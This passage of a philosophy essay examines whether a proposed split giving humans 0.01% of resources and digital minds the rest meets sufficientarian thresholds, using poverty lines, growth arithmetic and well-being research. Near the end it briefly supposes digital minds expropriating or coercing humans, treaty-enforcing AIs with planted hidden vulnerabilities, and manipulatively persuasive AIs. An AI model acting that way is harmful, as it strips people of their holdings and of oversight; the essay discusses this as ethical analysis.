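Martha Nussbaum's account can cover that kind of wrong. She bases her threshold on human dignity and lists ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health, practical reason, affiliation, play and control over one's environment. In her view, a decent political order must secure a threshold level of each for every citizen. As Timmer reports in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, she holds that a shortfall in any one is a failure of basic justice, however well a person does on the rest.

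Many items on the list cost money, but money alone can't secure all of them. Suppose humans hold 0.01% of a vast economy, and digital minds write the laws, run the courts and control the power supply. People might have better homes and medicine than anyone can buy today, but they would have little control over their environment, and no amount of medicine would make up for that. Humans who kept secure political rights might reach all ten thresholds with a smaller share. Shulman and Bostrom's comparison of humans with white rhinos fits poorly here, because a reserve can protect rhinos very well without giving them any say in how it is run.

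Nussbaum's view gives less guidance when capabilities conflict, because she regards them as incommensurable, with no common measure for comparing them. If one person lacks play and another lacks bodily health, each has priority over someone who has enough of both, but her list gives no way to decide which of them to help first. The same problem would arise if humans could get better medical care by giving up some political control. Nussbaum has suggested that such conflicts may call for a cost–benefit analysis, though she thinks it would not fully capture what is at stake.

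David Axelsen and Lasse Nielsen also use several thresholds. They define having enough as freedom from duress, or "the freedom from significant pressure against succeeding in central aspects of human life". They think that once people are free in this sense, it is plausible to be indifferent to who has more. But they allow that different freedoms may need different rules of distribution, and that some of these rules may have to consider relative shares, because how much others have can affect how free a person is. Legal disputes are a likely example, since a human with an excellent lawyer by present standards would be under severe pressure if the other side could run ten thousand digital ones.

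Philip Pettit, a republican philosopher whose view Nielsen describes, makes the political requirement stricter still. On his view, people are free only if nobody has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in their central life choices, even if that capacity is never used, and they need enough resources and opportunities to have that status. Humans could therefore lack enough even under kind digital rulers, if those rulers could cut off the human share whenever they liked. Elizabeth Anderson, who wants citizens to relate to one another with mutual respect, would have a similar worry. The percentages in the split don't settle whether humans would have enough on these views, because they don't specify who can take the resources back.

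Setting the threshold by capabilities rather than money could require far more than 0.01% of resources. Knight argues that giving capability thresholds lexical priority makes the familiar excesses of lexical priority more common, because the smallest shortfall in any one capability would justify forgoing benefits of any size above the threshold. Capabilities also come in degrees. Nussbaum's capability for life includes being able to live a life of normal length, which is largely a matter of years. If the last few humans with a rare disease needed one more healthy year to meet that standard, lexical priority would require providing it even if that took half of all resources.

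### Values that can be satiated

That drawback would be easier to justify on Nielsen's later view, which sets the threshold at the point where values are sated. Timmer notes that sufficientarians disagree about whether principles or values can be sated. "People should be free from deprivation" is a satiable principle. Once a woman is free from deprivation, calling her extremely free from deprivation adds nothing, though her life may still improve in many ways. Nielsen's claim is much stronger, because it implies that no further improvement in her life would matter for justice once her values are sated.

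The examples that make satiation plausible mostly concern basic needs. Timmer's example in *Thresholds in Distributive Justice* is nourishment. Someone with enough to eat may have reasons to want more food, but being better nourished isn't one of them. Clear examples are much harder to find at the level of flourishing. Friendship may be one, since a person has only so many hours to spend with friends. Length of life probably isn't. Eighty healthy years is a definite target, but someone who lives two hundred has more of the same good. If humans could become relevantly better off almost without limit, a satiation threshold would be so high that even policy A might not reach it.

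Liam Shields, who proposed the shift thesis, allows for a threshold even when our reasons to help someone are not fully satisfied. Sometimes a reason does run out, as when we help someone because she is poor and she stops being poor. But we may also have two reasons to help her, one that weakens as she becomes better off and another that stays the same. The threshold is then the point at which the constant reason begins to outweigh the weakening one. This fits flourishing better because it gives a definite point while allowing people above it to go on gaining. However, the threshold is only as precise as our judgement of how much each reason weighs.

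### More than one threshold

Nussbaum sets several thresholds, each on its own scale. Other sufficientarians set two or more on a single scale. Nielsen explains that this is appealing because the top threshold can be very high, which makes it more believable that inequalities above it are harmless, while the lower ones preserve the urgency of hunger and danger.

Benbaji's *Sufficiency or Priority?* gives weighted priority at each of its thresholds, one of which marks where luxury begins. People above it are so well off that any small benefit would bring them something like another holiday, an even better wine or a place among the world's richest people.

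Huseby ties the lower of his two thresholds to survival and security. In the first version of his view, published in 2010, the lower threshold only marked greater urgency, and both the positive and the negative thesis applied at the upper one. He later raised the lower threshold and moved the positive thesis down to it, leaving only the negative thesis at the upper one. This change bears directly on how to split resources between humans and digital minds, because even a philosopher who wanted a high threshold came to think that the special importance of having enough belongs at a lower one.

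Cholewa, in *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills*, combines a fixed threshold taken from Crisp with one that varies with relative fairness. Timmer's 2024 view has two thresholds. People who reach the deprivation threshold are no longer deprived, and people above the affluence threshold can live affluent lives, although their lives may still get better. Timmer doesn't say exactly where the affluence threshold lies but suggests freedom from duress, Huseby's contentment, Benbaji's luxury line or a fully flourishing life as possible models.

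Under the rule that connects the deprivation and affluence thresholds, freeing one generation from deprivation always outweighs providing affluence to another, however many people are in each. In every other case, freedom from deprivation has no lexical priority, and the competing benefits have to be weighed. Timmer illustrates this with a choice between one person in one generation and billions in another, setting the deprivation threshold at 10 and the affluence threshold at 100.

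| Distribution | One person | Billions of others |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | 10 | 10 |
| D2 | 9 | 10,000 |
| D3 | 10 | 100 |

D2 is better than D1, although it leaves one person deprived. The billions rise from 10 to 10,000, and their gains in the middle range, from 10 to 100, are large enough to outweigh a single unit for one person. D3 is better than D2 because D2's only advantage is affluence beyond 100, and no amount of that can outweigh the one person's deprivation.

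Timmer accepts that this makes some comparisons look odd. Someone at 9 has lexical priority over someone at 101 but only weighted priority over someone at 99, although the people at 99 and 101 are almost equally well off. He regards this as unavoidable for a view that only sometimes gives lexical priority.

He writes about justice between generations that don't overlap, though he thinks the view might also hold within a generation. Extending the view to humans and digital minds gives a mixed result. Suppose humans would be at 120 under the split, and each digital mind would be at 10,000. Under policy B, the humans would fall to 0 and the digital minds would become slightly more affluent. The lexical part of the rule forbids policy B, however many digital minds there are.

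Suppose the human share were cut to a tenth of its size, leaving humans at 20. Nobody would be deprived, so the lexical part doesn't apply, and the humans' loss of 100 units each would be weighed against small gains to the digital minds. Timmer leaves open how to do the weighing. If benefits are added up, the gains to enough digital minds would outweigh the humans' loss, so humans would be guaranteed freedom from deprivation but not the flourishing that the split promises. An egalitarian version might still protect them.

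### Raising the line from deprivation to flourishing

Timmer rejects solving this by extending lexical priority to everything below the affluence threshold. That would mean giving up large benefits for many people above the threshold to provide a minor one to someone who is already nearly affluent. He thinks that lexical priority makes sense for freedom from deprivation because its moral urgency is unmatched, and that the last step towards an affluent life isn't as urgent.

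Crisp's defence of absolute priority also depends on how low the threshold is. In one of his examples, the threshold is 25, the worst-off person is at 22 and everyone else is at 26. We can raise the worst-off person to 24 or everyone else to 100. Crisp chooses the worst-off person because he thinks there is something special to be said for helping them. That is easy to accept if 22 is a miserable life. It is much harder to accept, with the same numbers, if 25 is where flourishing begins and 22 is a comfortable life with a few disappointments.

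The plausibility of the headcount rule also depends on how high the threshold is. Timmer agrees with Shields that lifting one person just over the threshold instead of helping someone far below it seems unjust, unless the threshold is very low, as when everyone below it will die.

Timmer remarks that lexical priority for billionaires over multi-billionaires would escape his objection, though it might face others. This exception doesn't carry over to humans and digital minds, even if the split made humans billionaires and digital minds richer still. The remark is plausible because another billion does so little for a multi-billionaire, but it would do a great deal for a super-beneficiary.

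A low threshold also has a drawback, because it could leave humans with a poor share for a species that now controls nearly everything. The philosopher Axel Gosseries objects that a theory concerned only with deprivation would let one generation leave another with nothing more than freedom from deprivation. Such a theory would likewise let digital minds reduce the human share to whatever keeps people fed, housed and healthy. Humans could lose their travel, their art and most of their choices, and as long as nobody was deprived, they might have no grounds to call this unjust.

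So a defender of the split can promise humans either a modest life with almost absolute protection or a splendid one that large enough gains to others could override. Absolute protection for the splendid life would probably have to be justified by the terms of a bargain or a theory of ownership, because the moral urgency of deprivation doesn't justify it.

### Whether any threshold exists

Some critics think that no threshold exists, even a low one. Paula Casal finds it strange that people who reach a threshold "can suddenly plummet from having absolute priority to no priority whatsoever". Richard Arneson objects more generally that a small change in the factors that matter morally should not produce a large change in what we ought to do. Critics also question where a threshold could be set. When the philosopher Arthur Ripstein proposed that people should have the resources for meaningful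 agency, Arneson replied that agency comes in degrees and that no particular level of it generates demands of justice. Shlomi Segall goes further in *What Is the Point of Sufficiency?* (2014), arguing, according to the abstract on PhilArchive, that no fundamental value could ground the special importance of a threshold.

In *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, Timmer replies to Casal that the plummeting comes from priority, whether or not a theory has a threshold. Under Rawls's strict priority for basic liberties, people whose own liberties are secure while others lack theirs go from absolute priority to none, and may lose opportunities so that others can gain liberties. Few theories escape the problem, because any theory that includes several comparable goods needs rules for trading them off. The exceptions include theories that use a single simple measure,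 such as some forms of utilitarianism.

Rawls also relies on strict priorities, but that doesn't justify the sufficientarian's jump in priority at the threshold. Critics have attacked his priorities too, and Arneson can consistently reject both. Weighted priority is a better defence, because benefits above the threshold still count for something.

Timmer makes the familiar point that a boundary can be vague and still mark a difference, as day differs from night even though there is no exact moment when one becomes the other. In *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, he adds that we can often place people in a range without knowing its exact boundary. After the tsunami of 26 December 2004, nobody needed a precise definition of basic needs to see that many people in Indonesia, Sri Lanka, India and Thailand were deprived of them.

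These replies work well for deprivation. Policy B would clearly leave humans below any reasonable line, and the split would clearly put them above it if growth were large enough and the people in charge divided the human share fairly. The replies work less well for flourishing, where the disputed range is wide. Reasonable people will disagree about whether a rich, healthy person with no political power is flourishing. The analogy with nightfall is also less reassuring when priority is lexical. Very little usually depends on the exact time of nightfall, but under lexical priority the use of an enormous surplus could depend on the last unit below the line.

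Timmer's most ambitious reply is that a threshold needn't be a fact to be discovered. He finds two kinds of threshold in Frankfurt's definition. The level at which a person actually is content is a natural threshold, like the number of calories needed for survival. The level at which it is reasonable to be content is a political threshold, because it depends on what people owe each other. Even if critics are right that natural thresholds don't exist or don't matter to justice, a political threshold is justified if the most plausible conception of justice includes one. Its exact position may be arbitrary, but a fair democratic procedure can settle it provisionally, as long as people can challenge the result. For unclear cases, Timmer suggests treating the person as below the threshold, or putting the burden of proof on those who say the person is above it.

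This seems a good answer for humans today. Legislatures often set poverty lines and minimum standards, and a line can be useful even if a slightly different one would have worked as well. The answer is less helpful for the split between humans and digital minds, because a fair procedure needs an agreed list of participants. If every digital mind had a vote, they could soon outnumber humans and set the human threshold as low as they liked. If only humans voted, they would have a strong reason to define "enough" as something close to policy A. And if what is reasonable depends on what humans and digital minds owe each other, the threshold can't be used to show digital minds that the human share is fair unless they already accept some view of those obligations.

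Timmer's advice on unclear cases is more useful because it doesn't require agreement on exactly where the threshold lies. Under this advice, as long as it was uncertain whether humans had enough under the split, the digital minds would have to treat them as if they did not. Doubling the human share would take about a hundredth of one per cent of the digital minds' resources.

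## How large a share the threshold requires

Once someone has put a yearly price on having enough, the share of resources that humans need follows from one line of arithmetic. Let N be the number of humans, T the yearly cost of keeping one human at the threshold, and W the total yearly output of the economy:

required share = N × T / W

The split sets the human share at 0.01%. Divided evenly, that is enough for every human only if W is at least ten thousand times N × T. Growth in output lowers the required share, while a larger population or a higher threshold raises it. As long as only humans have a claim to enough, the number of digital minds doesn't affect the required share.

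### The split in today's money

Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) October forecasts, puts world output in 2026 at a little over $128 trillion. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives a mid-year population of 8.3 billion. Output per person is therefore about $15,400 a year, and 0.01% of that is $1.54. With a rounder output figure of $120 trillion, close to the $118 trillion that the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) gives for 2025, 0.01% of output per person is about $1.45.

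For a 0.01% share to provide $10,000 a year per person, output would have to be about 6,500 times today's, or 6,900 times using the rounder figure. For $30,000 per person, it would have to be about 19,500 or 20,700 times today's.

These figures use market exchange rates, which understate what people in poor countries can buy, because rent and haircuts cost less there. In April, the IMF forecast 2026 output of $126 trillion at market rates and $223 trillion at purchasing power parity, which corrects for this. With that correction, 0.01% of output is worth $2.68 a person, and output would have to grow about 3,700-fold for that share to provide $10,000 each. The market-rate multiples used below are therefore too high by a factor of less than two.

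A few thousandfold is a lot of growth by historical standards. The IMF expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At 3.4% a year, output would take about 260 years to reach 6,500 times its present size. If it doubled every year, it would take less than 13. So the split looks generous only if digital minds make growth enormously faster, and even then humans would have to get through the years before output grew that much.

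People may not be able to top up a small share by working. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if firms keep producing digital minds until wages only just cover the cost of running one more, wages could fall too low to keep a human alive. Humans would then have to live on what they own or what others give them, so T would have to cover the whole cost of a life.

### What a decent life costs

The World Bank's poverty lines are the best-known estimates of what a minimum standard of living costs. Since June 2025, its extreme poverty line has been $3.00 a day per person, in 2021 prices adjusted for purchasing power. This is the median of the national poverty lines of low-income countries. The same method gives $4.20 for lower-middle-income countries and $8.30 for upper-middle-income ones. The Bank also uses a "prosperity" standard of $28 a day, roughly the typical income in countries when they joined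 the high-income group.

The table below shows the share of 2026 output that would bring all 8.3 billion people to each of several levels, and how much output would have to grow for 0.01% of it to be enough.

| Level | Cost per person a year | Share of 2026 output | Growth needed under the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 a day | $1,095 | 7% | 710 times |
| $8.30 a day | $3,030 | 20% | 2,000 times |
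| $28 a day | $10,220 | 66% | 6,600 times |
| An income of $30,000 | $30,000 | 195% | 19,500 times |
| An income of $100,000 | $100,000 | 650% | 65,000 times |

Prices have risen by about a fifth since 2021, which raises the first three rows a little. Correcting for purchasing power would lower every row by about 40%. With or without these adjustments, 0.01% of today's output wouldn't pay for two days at the lowest line.

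Money is an unreliable measure here because prices could change drastically in an economy run mostly by digital minds. Digital minds would want electricity, and perhaps land, and could bid up the price of both. Output might grow a thousandfold, mainly in computing, while a human's food and heating became more expensive. Estimates in physical units avoid this problem.

In *Providing decent living with minimum energy* (2020), Joel Millward-Hopkins, Julia Steinberger and colleagues added up the energy needed to provide a list of goods. For each person, the list includes about 15 square metres of living space, 50 litres of water a day and between 5,000 and 15,000 kilometres of travel a year. It also includes food, schooling, health care, a phone for everyone over ten and a laptop for each household. They concluded that the whole world could have all this in 2050 for about 15 gigajoules per person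 a year, less than half of today's average. The estimate assumes very efficient technology and an almost equal distribution, so it is closer to a lower bound than a forecast.

In *Material Requirements of Decent Living Standards*, Johan Vélez-Henao and Stefan Pauliuk (2023) estimated that decent living requires about six tonnes of materials per person per year, with a range from three to fourteen depending mostly on how people eat, live and travel. In *How much growth is required to achieve good lives for all?*, Jason Hickel and Dylan Sullivan (2024) estimated that decent living for 8.5 billion people would take about 30% of the energy and materials the world now uses.

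Millward-Hopkins and colleagues' budget of 15 gigajoules per person per year is a steady flow of a little under 500 watts, or about four terawatts (trillion watts) for 8.3 billion people. If that were 0.01% of all the energy in use, the total would be 40,000 terawatts, nearly a quarter of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An economy confined to this planet would have trouble growing that large without overheating it. If the economy expanded into space and captured all of the sun's output, 0.01% of it would give each living person more than four terawatts, which is more than the budget for everyone alive.

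Bostrom and Shulman point out that the overwhelming majority of future resources, even within the solar system, lie in outer space. So whether 0.01% is enough depends less on exactly how much a decent life requires than on whether the economy expands beyond Earth and humans get a share of the resources there.

### Whether well-being levels off with income

If extra money stopped making people better off above some income, that income would be a natural candidate for T, and it would fit the view that the threshold is the point where a value is sated. Psychologists have argued for more than a decade about whether there is such an income.

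Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of Americans. Respondents reported how they had felt the day before and rated their lives as a whole. Daily feelings improved with household income only up to about $75,000, while life ratings kept rising. Matthew Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, used a phone app to ask 33,391 employed American adults at random moments how they felt. In about 1.7 million reports, he found no income level at which feelings stopped improving.

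The two sides then re-analysed the data together. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), Killingsworth, Kahneman and Barbara Mellers argued that the Gallup questions had mostly measured unhappiness. Nearly all the happy respondents gave the best possible answers, so their scores had little room to rise with income. In Killingsworth's data, happiness levelled off at around $100,000 for the least happy fifth. It kept rising with income for most others, and among the happiest 30% it rose faster above $100,000 than below.

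Later work hasn't produced a clear ceiling either. Mikkel Bennedsen (2024) re-examined the data and found evidence of a plateau around $200,000. In *Money and Happiness* (2024), Killingsworth added surveys of people worth millions of dollars and reported that they were considerably happier than people earning over $500,000 a year. That comparison combines surveys of different groups, so I would give it less weight than the earlier studies.

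All of these studies are correlational, and people who are happy for other reasons may also earn more. *Wealth redistribution promotes happiness* (Ryan Dwyer and Elizabeth Dunn, 2022) reports a better test of cause. Two donors gave 200 people in seven countries $10,000 each, and the researchers compared them with 100 people who got nothing. The money made recipients happier, and the gain was about three times as large in the lower-income countries as in the richer ones. The gain was still detectable at household incomes of up to $123,000.

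None of this helps much with a satiation threshold. A defender of the split who wanted to set T at a plateau would have to choose between $100,000, $200,000 and no plateau. If the first two figures are treated as the cost of one person's life, they imply growth of about 65,000 and 130,000 times. But they are household incomes, so the cost per person would be lower.

The effect of income is also small. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers report that median happiness differs by only about five points on a 100-point scale between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. If happiness rises with the logarithm of income, that is about four points for each tenfold increase. Policy A would give humans 10,000 times as much income as the split, which is four tenfold increases, so at the same rate they would be about 16 points happier. This extrapolation goes absurdly far beyond the data, but it suggests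 that the human loss from giving up policy A might be noticeable even if everyone had a comfortable income under the split.

### The three minimum levels

Bostrom and Shulman describe the cases for their three minimum levels as plausible but "decreasingly strong".

The strongest case is for the principle that everybody should have access to at least a fantastically good life. This is a sufficiency principle with a very high threshold, but it doesn't specify a percentage of resources. Advanced AI might make possible perfect health, extreme longevity, "superhappiness", better cognition, material riches and virtual experiences beyond anything now available. Much of this could be cheap, because cures are expensive to discover but often inexpensive to manufacture, and virtual worlds can be copied like other software.

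But Bostrom and Shulman include the option of "posthuman" development in the minimum, and that could require a lot of resources. A person who became a digital mind could, like a super-beneficiary, keep using extra hardware to gain more experienced life. If a fantastically good life includes as much of this as anyone wants, T has no clear upper limit. If it includes only the chance to become a digital mind running at ordinary speed, T might fall, because a digital mind may need fewer resources than a human body.

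They next suggest that everybody should have at least one quadrillionth (a thousandth of a trillionth) of the resources in the accessible universe, assuming no extraterrestrials have a claim to them. For 8.3 billion people, that is 0.00083% of the total, about a twelfth of the human share under the split. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom estimated that probes sent from Earth could eventually reach between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 2 × 10²⁰ stars, depending on their speed. A quadrillionth of that is between 6,000 and 200,000 stars for each person. Nobody could plausibly need this much to have enough, so it must be justified by something else, such as a right to an equal part of what nobody yet owns.

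They think the case is weakest for having incumbent humanity control a significant fraction, such as 10%, of all accessible natural resources and wealth, with a broad distribution. A 10% share of today's output would give each person $1,540 a year, and output would have to grow to only 6.5 times its current size to provide $10,000 each. That would take about 56 years at 3.4% annual growth, so only this one of the two percentage minimums could support people without a dramatic acceleration in growth.

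The three levels also handle inequality among humans better than the split, which gives 0.01% to humans as a group. The fantastically good life and the quadrillionth are set per person, and the 10% level includes a broad distribution.

The required share also depends on who counts as "humanity". Bostrom and Shulman think it possible that past generations should be equal beneficiaries, because the dead arguably benefit when others carry out their wishes. Demographers put the number of people ever born at around 117 billion, about fourteen times the number alive. Equal shares for the dead would cut each living person's share to about a fourteenth, and output would have to grow about 90,000-fold for the split to provide $10,000 each. Bostrom and Shulman find a smaller allowance for the dead more plausible, such as a little over 1% of humanity's allocation, which would make almost no difference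 to the living.

### A fixed share or a guaranteed floor

Instead of a fixed share, humans could have a guaranteed floor, with each human getting at least T, whatever fraction of output that takes. Once the economy has grown enough for 0.01% of output to provide T for every human, the guarantee requires no more than that share. Before then, it can require a much larger one.

| Output compared with 2026 | What 0.01% gives each person | Share needed for $10,000 each |
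|---|---|---|
| The same | $1.54 | 65% |
| 10 times | $15 | 6.5% |
| 100 times | $154 | 0.65% |
| 1,000 times | $1,540 | 0.065% |
| 10,000 times | $15,400 | 0.0065% |

If the 0.01% share applied from the start, humans would starve before growth could make them rich. Even after a hundredfold expansion, each person would have $154 a year. Presumably nobody intends this, and Shulman and Bostrom describe an eventual division without giving a timetable. Any version of the split that a sufficientarian could accept needs one. The last column of the table sets a minimum for that timetable, because the human share can shrink only as fast as output grows.

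A floor of $10,000 for every human would cost digital minds little. After tenfold growth, it would take 6.5% of output, and the remaining 93.5% would still be more than nine times the size of today's economy. After hundredfold growth, it would take less than 1%.

A utilitarian who wants digital minds to have nearly everything might not object to this schedule. As Bostrom and Shulman note, total views in population ethics value good things equally wherever and whenever they happen, so the resources allotted to them could lie mostly in distant galaxies and the far future. Humans could then take their 0.01% early and close to home. Suppose the economy grew to a million times its present size and stayed that size for a thousand years. One ten-thousandth of its output over that period would equal a hundred thousand years of today's entire output, so taking a few decades of present output in advance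 would use little of the human share. The main drawback would be any delay to growth, but humans already consume most of what the world produces and the economy still grows.

Growth might also stall. If output reached only a thousand times today's level, a permanent share of 0.01% would leave everyone at about the World Bank's poverty line of $4.20 a day. A floor would protect them and would take 0.065% of output. It would fail only if the economy shrank so far that N × T came close to W, in which case no other guarantee would hold either.

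The human population will probably grow too, which lowers each person's part of a fixed total. The UN (2024) expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and the Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092. Either peak would raise the growth needed for $10,000 each from about 6,500 times to a little over 8,000. But both projections assume that people will keep dying at roughly the ages they do now. With the extreme longevity that Bostrom and Shulman expect, and something like the present 130 million births a year, the population would initially grow by about 1.6% a year. Once output stopped growing, each person's part of a fixed share would shrink without limit. With a per-person floor, the total cost would rise instead, and the digital minds who paid for it would have reason to ask for limits on human births.

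If the human share is fixed, inequality raises the output needed for people to have enough by more than population growth does. The *World Inequality Report 2022* (Chancel, Piketty and colleagues) estimates that the poorest half of the world gets 8.5% of income and owns 2% of wealth. If humans divided their 0.01% as unequally as they now divide income, the poorest half would average 17% of the mean, and output would have to grow about 38,000-fold before they averaged $10,000. If they divided it as they divide wealth, output would have to grow about 160,000-fold. The second case may be more realistic, because people whose labour is worth little would live mainly on what they own.

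Current growth doesn't suggest that the gains will spread by themselves. The Korea Times reports that the IMF found 32 countries accounted for 95% of global growth in October, down from 54 in April, and that the United States and China made up more than three quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment. A sufficientarian should therefore prefer the floor, since a percentage for the whole species is at best a way to fund it.

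A fixed share is easy to verify, whereas a floor needs someone to decide what enough costs and keep the figure up to date. A share also lets humans gain from growth automatically, which matters if the threshold rises over time. The sensible arrangement is probably to give each person an equal part of the human share or the floor, whichever is larger.

### Security against upheaval

Both arrangements depend on humans keeping what they have. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars, revolutions and expropriations continue at their historical intervals but on the timescale of digital minds, a person would have to survive an implausibly large number of them in a normal lifespan.

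Suppose a society has one upheaval a century on average, and a digital society lives through a thousand years in each calendar year. It would then have ten upheavals a year, or 800 over an eighty-year human life. If each had a 1% chance of wiping out human holdings, someone born at the start would have about one chance in 3,000 of still having hers at eighty. To give her a 90% chance, the risk from each upheaval would have to be about one in 7,600.

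A larger share would be a poor substitute for stability. Suppose each upheaval halved what humans had left. If they started with 10% of resources instead of 0.01%, they could absorb about ten more upheavals before falling to the same amount. At ten upheavals a year, the thousandfold larger share would delay that point by about a year.

The warning depends on a condition that may not hold. Faster thinking doesn't proportionately speed up building power stations or moving armies, so some upheavals would still take calendar years. Digital societies might also be far more stable than ours. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AI could enforce treaties and constitutions permanently, through exact copies of minds committed to upholding them. Shulman and Bostrom similarly propose creating a supermajority of digital minds who live well and want to preserve the protections for humans.

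Humans would need to trust the enforcers, which would be difficult. Two parties could build a "treaty bot" together, but this fails if one can't detect a hidden vulnerability the other has planted. Or the less capable party could design the bot and the more capable one inspect it, but this fails if the less capable party can't build a good enough one. Humans would be the less capable party, and the gap would grow. They would do best to settle these protections early, while they can still understand what they are agreeing to.

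The location of the resources also matters. Existing property law barely addresses who owns the rest of the solar system, and Bostrom and Shulman think that current territorial and property arrangements offer no stable framework for it. They add that a society with access to space could quickly outgrow one without it and then easily coerce it. A human share consisting of distant stars would be worth only what digital minds chose to pay for it. Shares in computing firms would also be vulnerable, because an attacker could seize the hardware intact by hacking or replacing the minds that ran on it.

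A floor paid each year by digital taxpayers would be no safer, since one vote could end it. The essentials would probably be most secure if humans owned them and could operate them themselves. In a sunny place, ten to fifteen square metres of solar panels would supply roughly the energy that Millward-Hopkins and colleagues budget for one person. Farmland, housing, water and clinics would take more resources, but still a negligible part of a solar-system economy. Physical possession would help only against digital minds unwilling to take these things by force.

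## Whether the threshold rises as possibilities expand

A floor of $10,000 a year becomes cheap after output grows a few thousandfold only because the floor stays fixed. Standards of a decent life have changed in the past. In *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (1983), the economist Amartya Sen recalls that surveys in York, using one fixed standard, found 31% of working-class people in poverty in 1936 and less than 3% in 1951. Yet for 1960 the sociologist Peter Townsend, using a line 40% above the basic rate of state assistance plus rent, counted as many as one Briton in seven as poor. Sen thinks the improvement was real and that many people still lacked what they rightly saw as necessities.

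The same could happen to humans under the split. Doing the same things might cost more in a richer society. People might find it harder to be content or free beside others who have far more. New goods, such as much longer lives, might also change what a good human life includes. These pressures on the threshold differ in strength, and only some are good reasons to enlarge the human share.

### The arithmetic of a rising threshold

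Let T0 be the yearly cost of having enough today, G the number of times output has grown, and e a number that measures how strongly the threshold follows growth:

T = T0 × G^e

If e is 0, the threshold never moves. If e is 1, it doubles whenever output doubles, and if e is 0.5, it doubles when output quadruples. As long as the human population N stays the same, and W0 is today's output, humans need this share of the total:

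required share = (N × T0 / W0) × G^(e − 1)

With T0 at $10,000 and output rounded to $120 trillion, the part in brackets is about 69%. The table uses G = 6,900, which is just enough growth for 0.01% of output to provide $10,000 per person. The last column gives the growth needed for 0.01% to be enough if the threshold kept rising.

| e | Threshold per person | Required human share | Growth the split needs |
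|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | 0.01% | 6,900 times |
| 0.25 | $91,000 | 0.09% | 130,000 times |
| 0.5 | $830,000 | 0.83% | 48 million times |
| 0.75 | $7.6 million | 7.6% | 2.3 quadrillion times |
| 1 | $69 million | 69% | No amount |

If e is below 1, the split succeeds once the economy is large enough, but in practice the economy may never reach that size. At e = 0.75, and with today's output per unit of energy, the economy would need the full energy output of more than a hundred suns before 0.01% was enough. The sun gives off about twenty trillion times as much energy as humanity now uses.

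The limit on e therefore depends on how much growth there will be. The split would work for e up to about 0.36 with millionfold growth, 0.57 with billionfold growth, and 0.68 with trillionfold growth. A 10% share, the most generous of Bostrom and Shulman's three minimum levels, would be enough for any e up to about 0.78 even at G = 6,900.

A single e is a simplification, because some parts of a household budget rise with growth and others don't. Over long periods, the parts that rise come to make up most of the budget. Suppose $9,000 of the $10,000 never changed, and only the remaining $1,000 rose in step with output. After 6,900-fold growth, the threshold would be about $6.9 million and humans would need almost 7% of everything. So showing that most of what people need will stay cheap isn't enough to defend the split.

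### The same life at a higher price

Adam Smith observed in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but that in most of Europe in his own time, a day-labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Custom had made leather shoes a necessity in England in the same way.

Sen uses Smith's example to settle a dispute over whether poverty is absolute or relative. The labourer needs to be able to appear in public without shame, not to be as free from shame as his neighbours. A Roman needed the same ability but could have it without linen. The capability is the same in both societies, but the goods it requires differ. Sen concludes that poverty is "an absolute notion in the space of capabilities" that often takes a relative form when measured in goods or income.

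Sen's other examples have less to do with feelings. If schools assume that every child can watch television at home, a child without one may be unable to follow the lessons. In a society where most families own cars, public transport may be so poor that a family without a car can't get around, though the same family might have managed well in a poorer country. Widespread ownership of refrigerators can change how shops sell food, making life harder for anyone without one. In each case, other people's wealth changes the surroundings, so someone whose income has stayed the same can do less with it.

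The car example also applies to a world of digital minds. Supermarkets, buses and hospitals are affordable partly because millions of people with bodies use them. If nearly all trade took place between minds without bodies, firms might run these services down or charge more for them. This is a reason to expect T to rise, but probably by a limited amount and not in proportion to output. Feeding eight billion people wouldn't cost ten times as much just because the digital economy had grown another tenfold.

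Bostrom and Shulman give a more worrying example. They expect some AIs to be extremely persuasive, and suggest that people might need guardian AIs, or personal assistants, to help them judge other AIs' arguments. Forming one's own opinions is an old capability, but in such a world it would require a new and possibly expensive good. The price might also keep rising, because a guardian would have to keep up with the persuasive AIs to be of much use.

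Smith's own example transfers less well. He attributes the shame of going without linen to a presumption that nobody could become so poor without "extreme bad conduct". Nobody would presume that about a human who had less than a digital mind because of a general agreement on how to divide the world. Sen notes that some needs, such as nutrition, cost roughly the same everywhere, while the cost of avoiding shame, keeping one's self-respect or joining in the life of a community varies enormously. For humans under the split, the main concern is the cost of joining in.

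### Poverty lines in official use

In *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, Timmer calls a threshold absolute if its level doesn't depend on how much others have, and relative if it depends on the actual distribution. Governments and international bodies use both kinds.

The World Bank's extreme poverty line is absolute, because it represents the same purchasing power in every country. The Bank raised the line from $2.15 to $3.00 a day, but its *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) attributes only about $0.35 of the increase to new price data. Most of the rest came from poor countries that had raised their own poverty lines, largely because better surveys had recorded more consumption. The Bank regards $3.00 as a more accurate measure of the same basic standard, so the increase doesn't show that poor people now need more.

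By contrast, the World Bank says that its new poverty lines for middle-income countries partly reflect rising standards of what counts as poverty. The line for upper-middle-income countries rose by 21%, from $6.85 to $8.30. A country's measured poverty can therefore rise even if nobody in it has become worse off.

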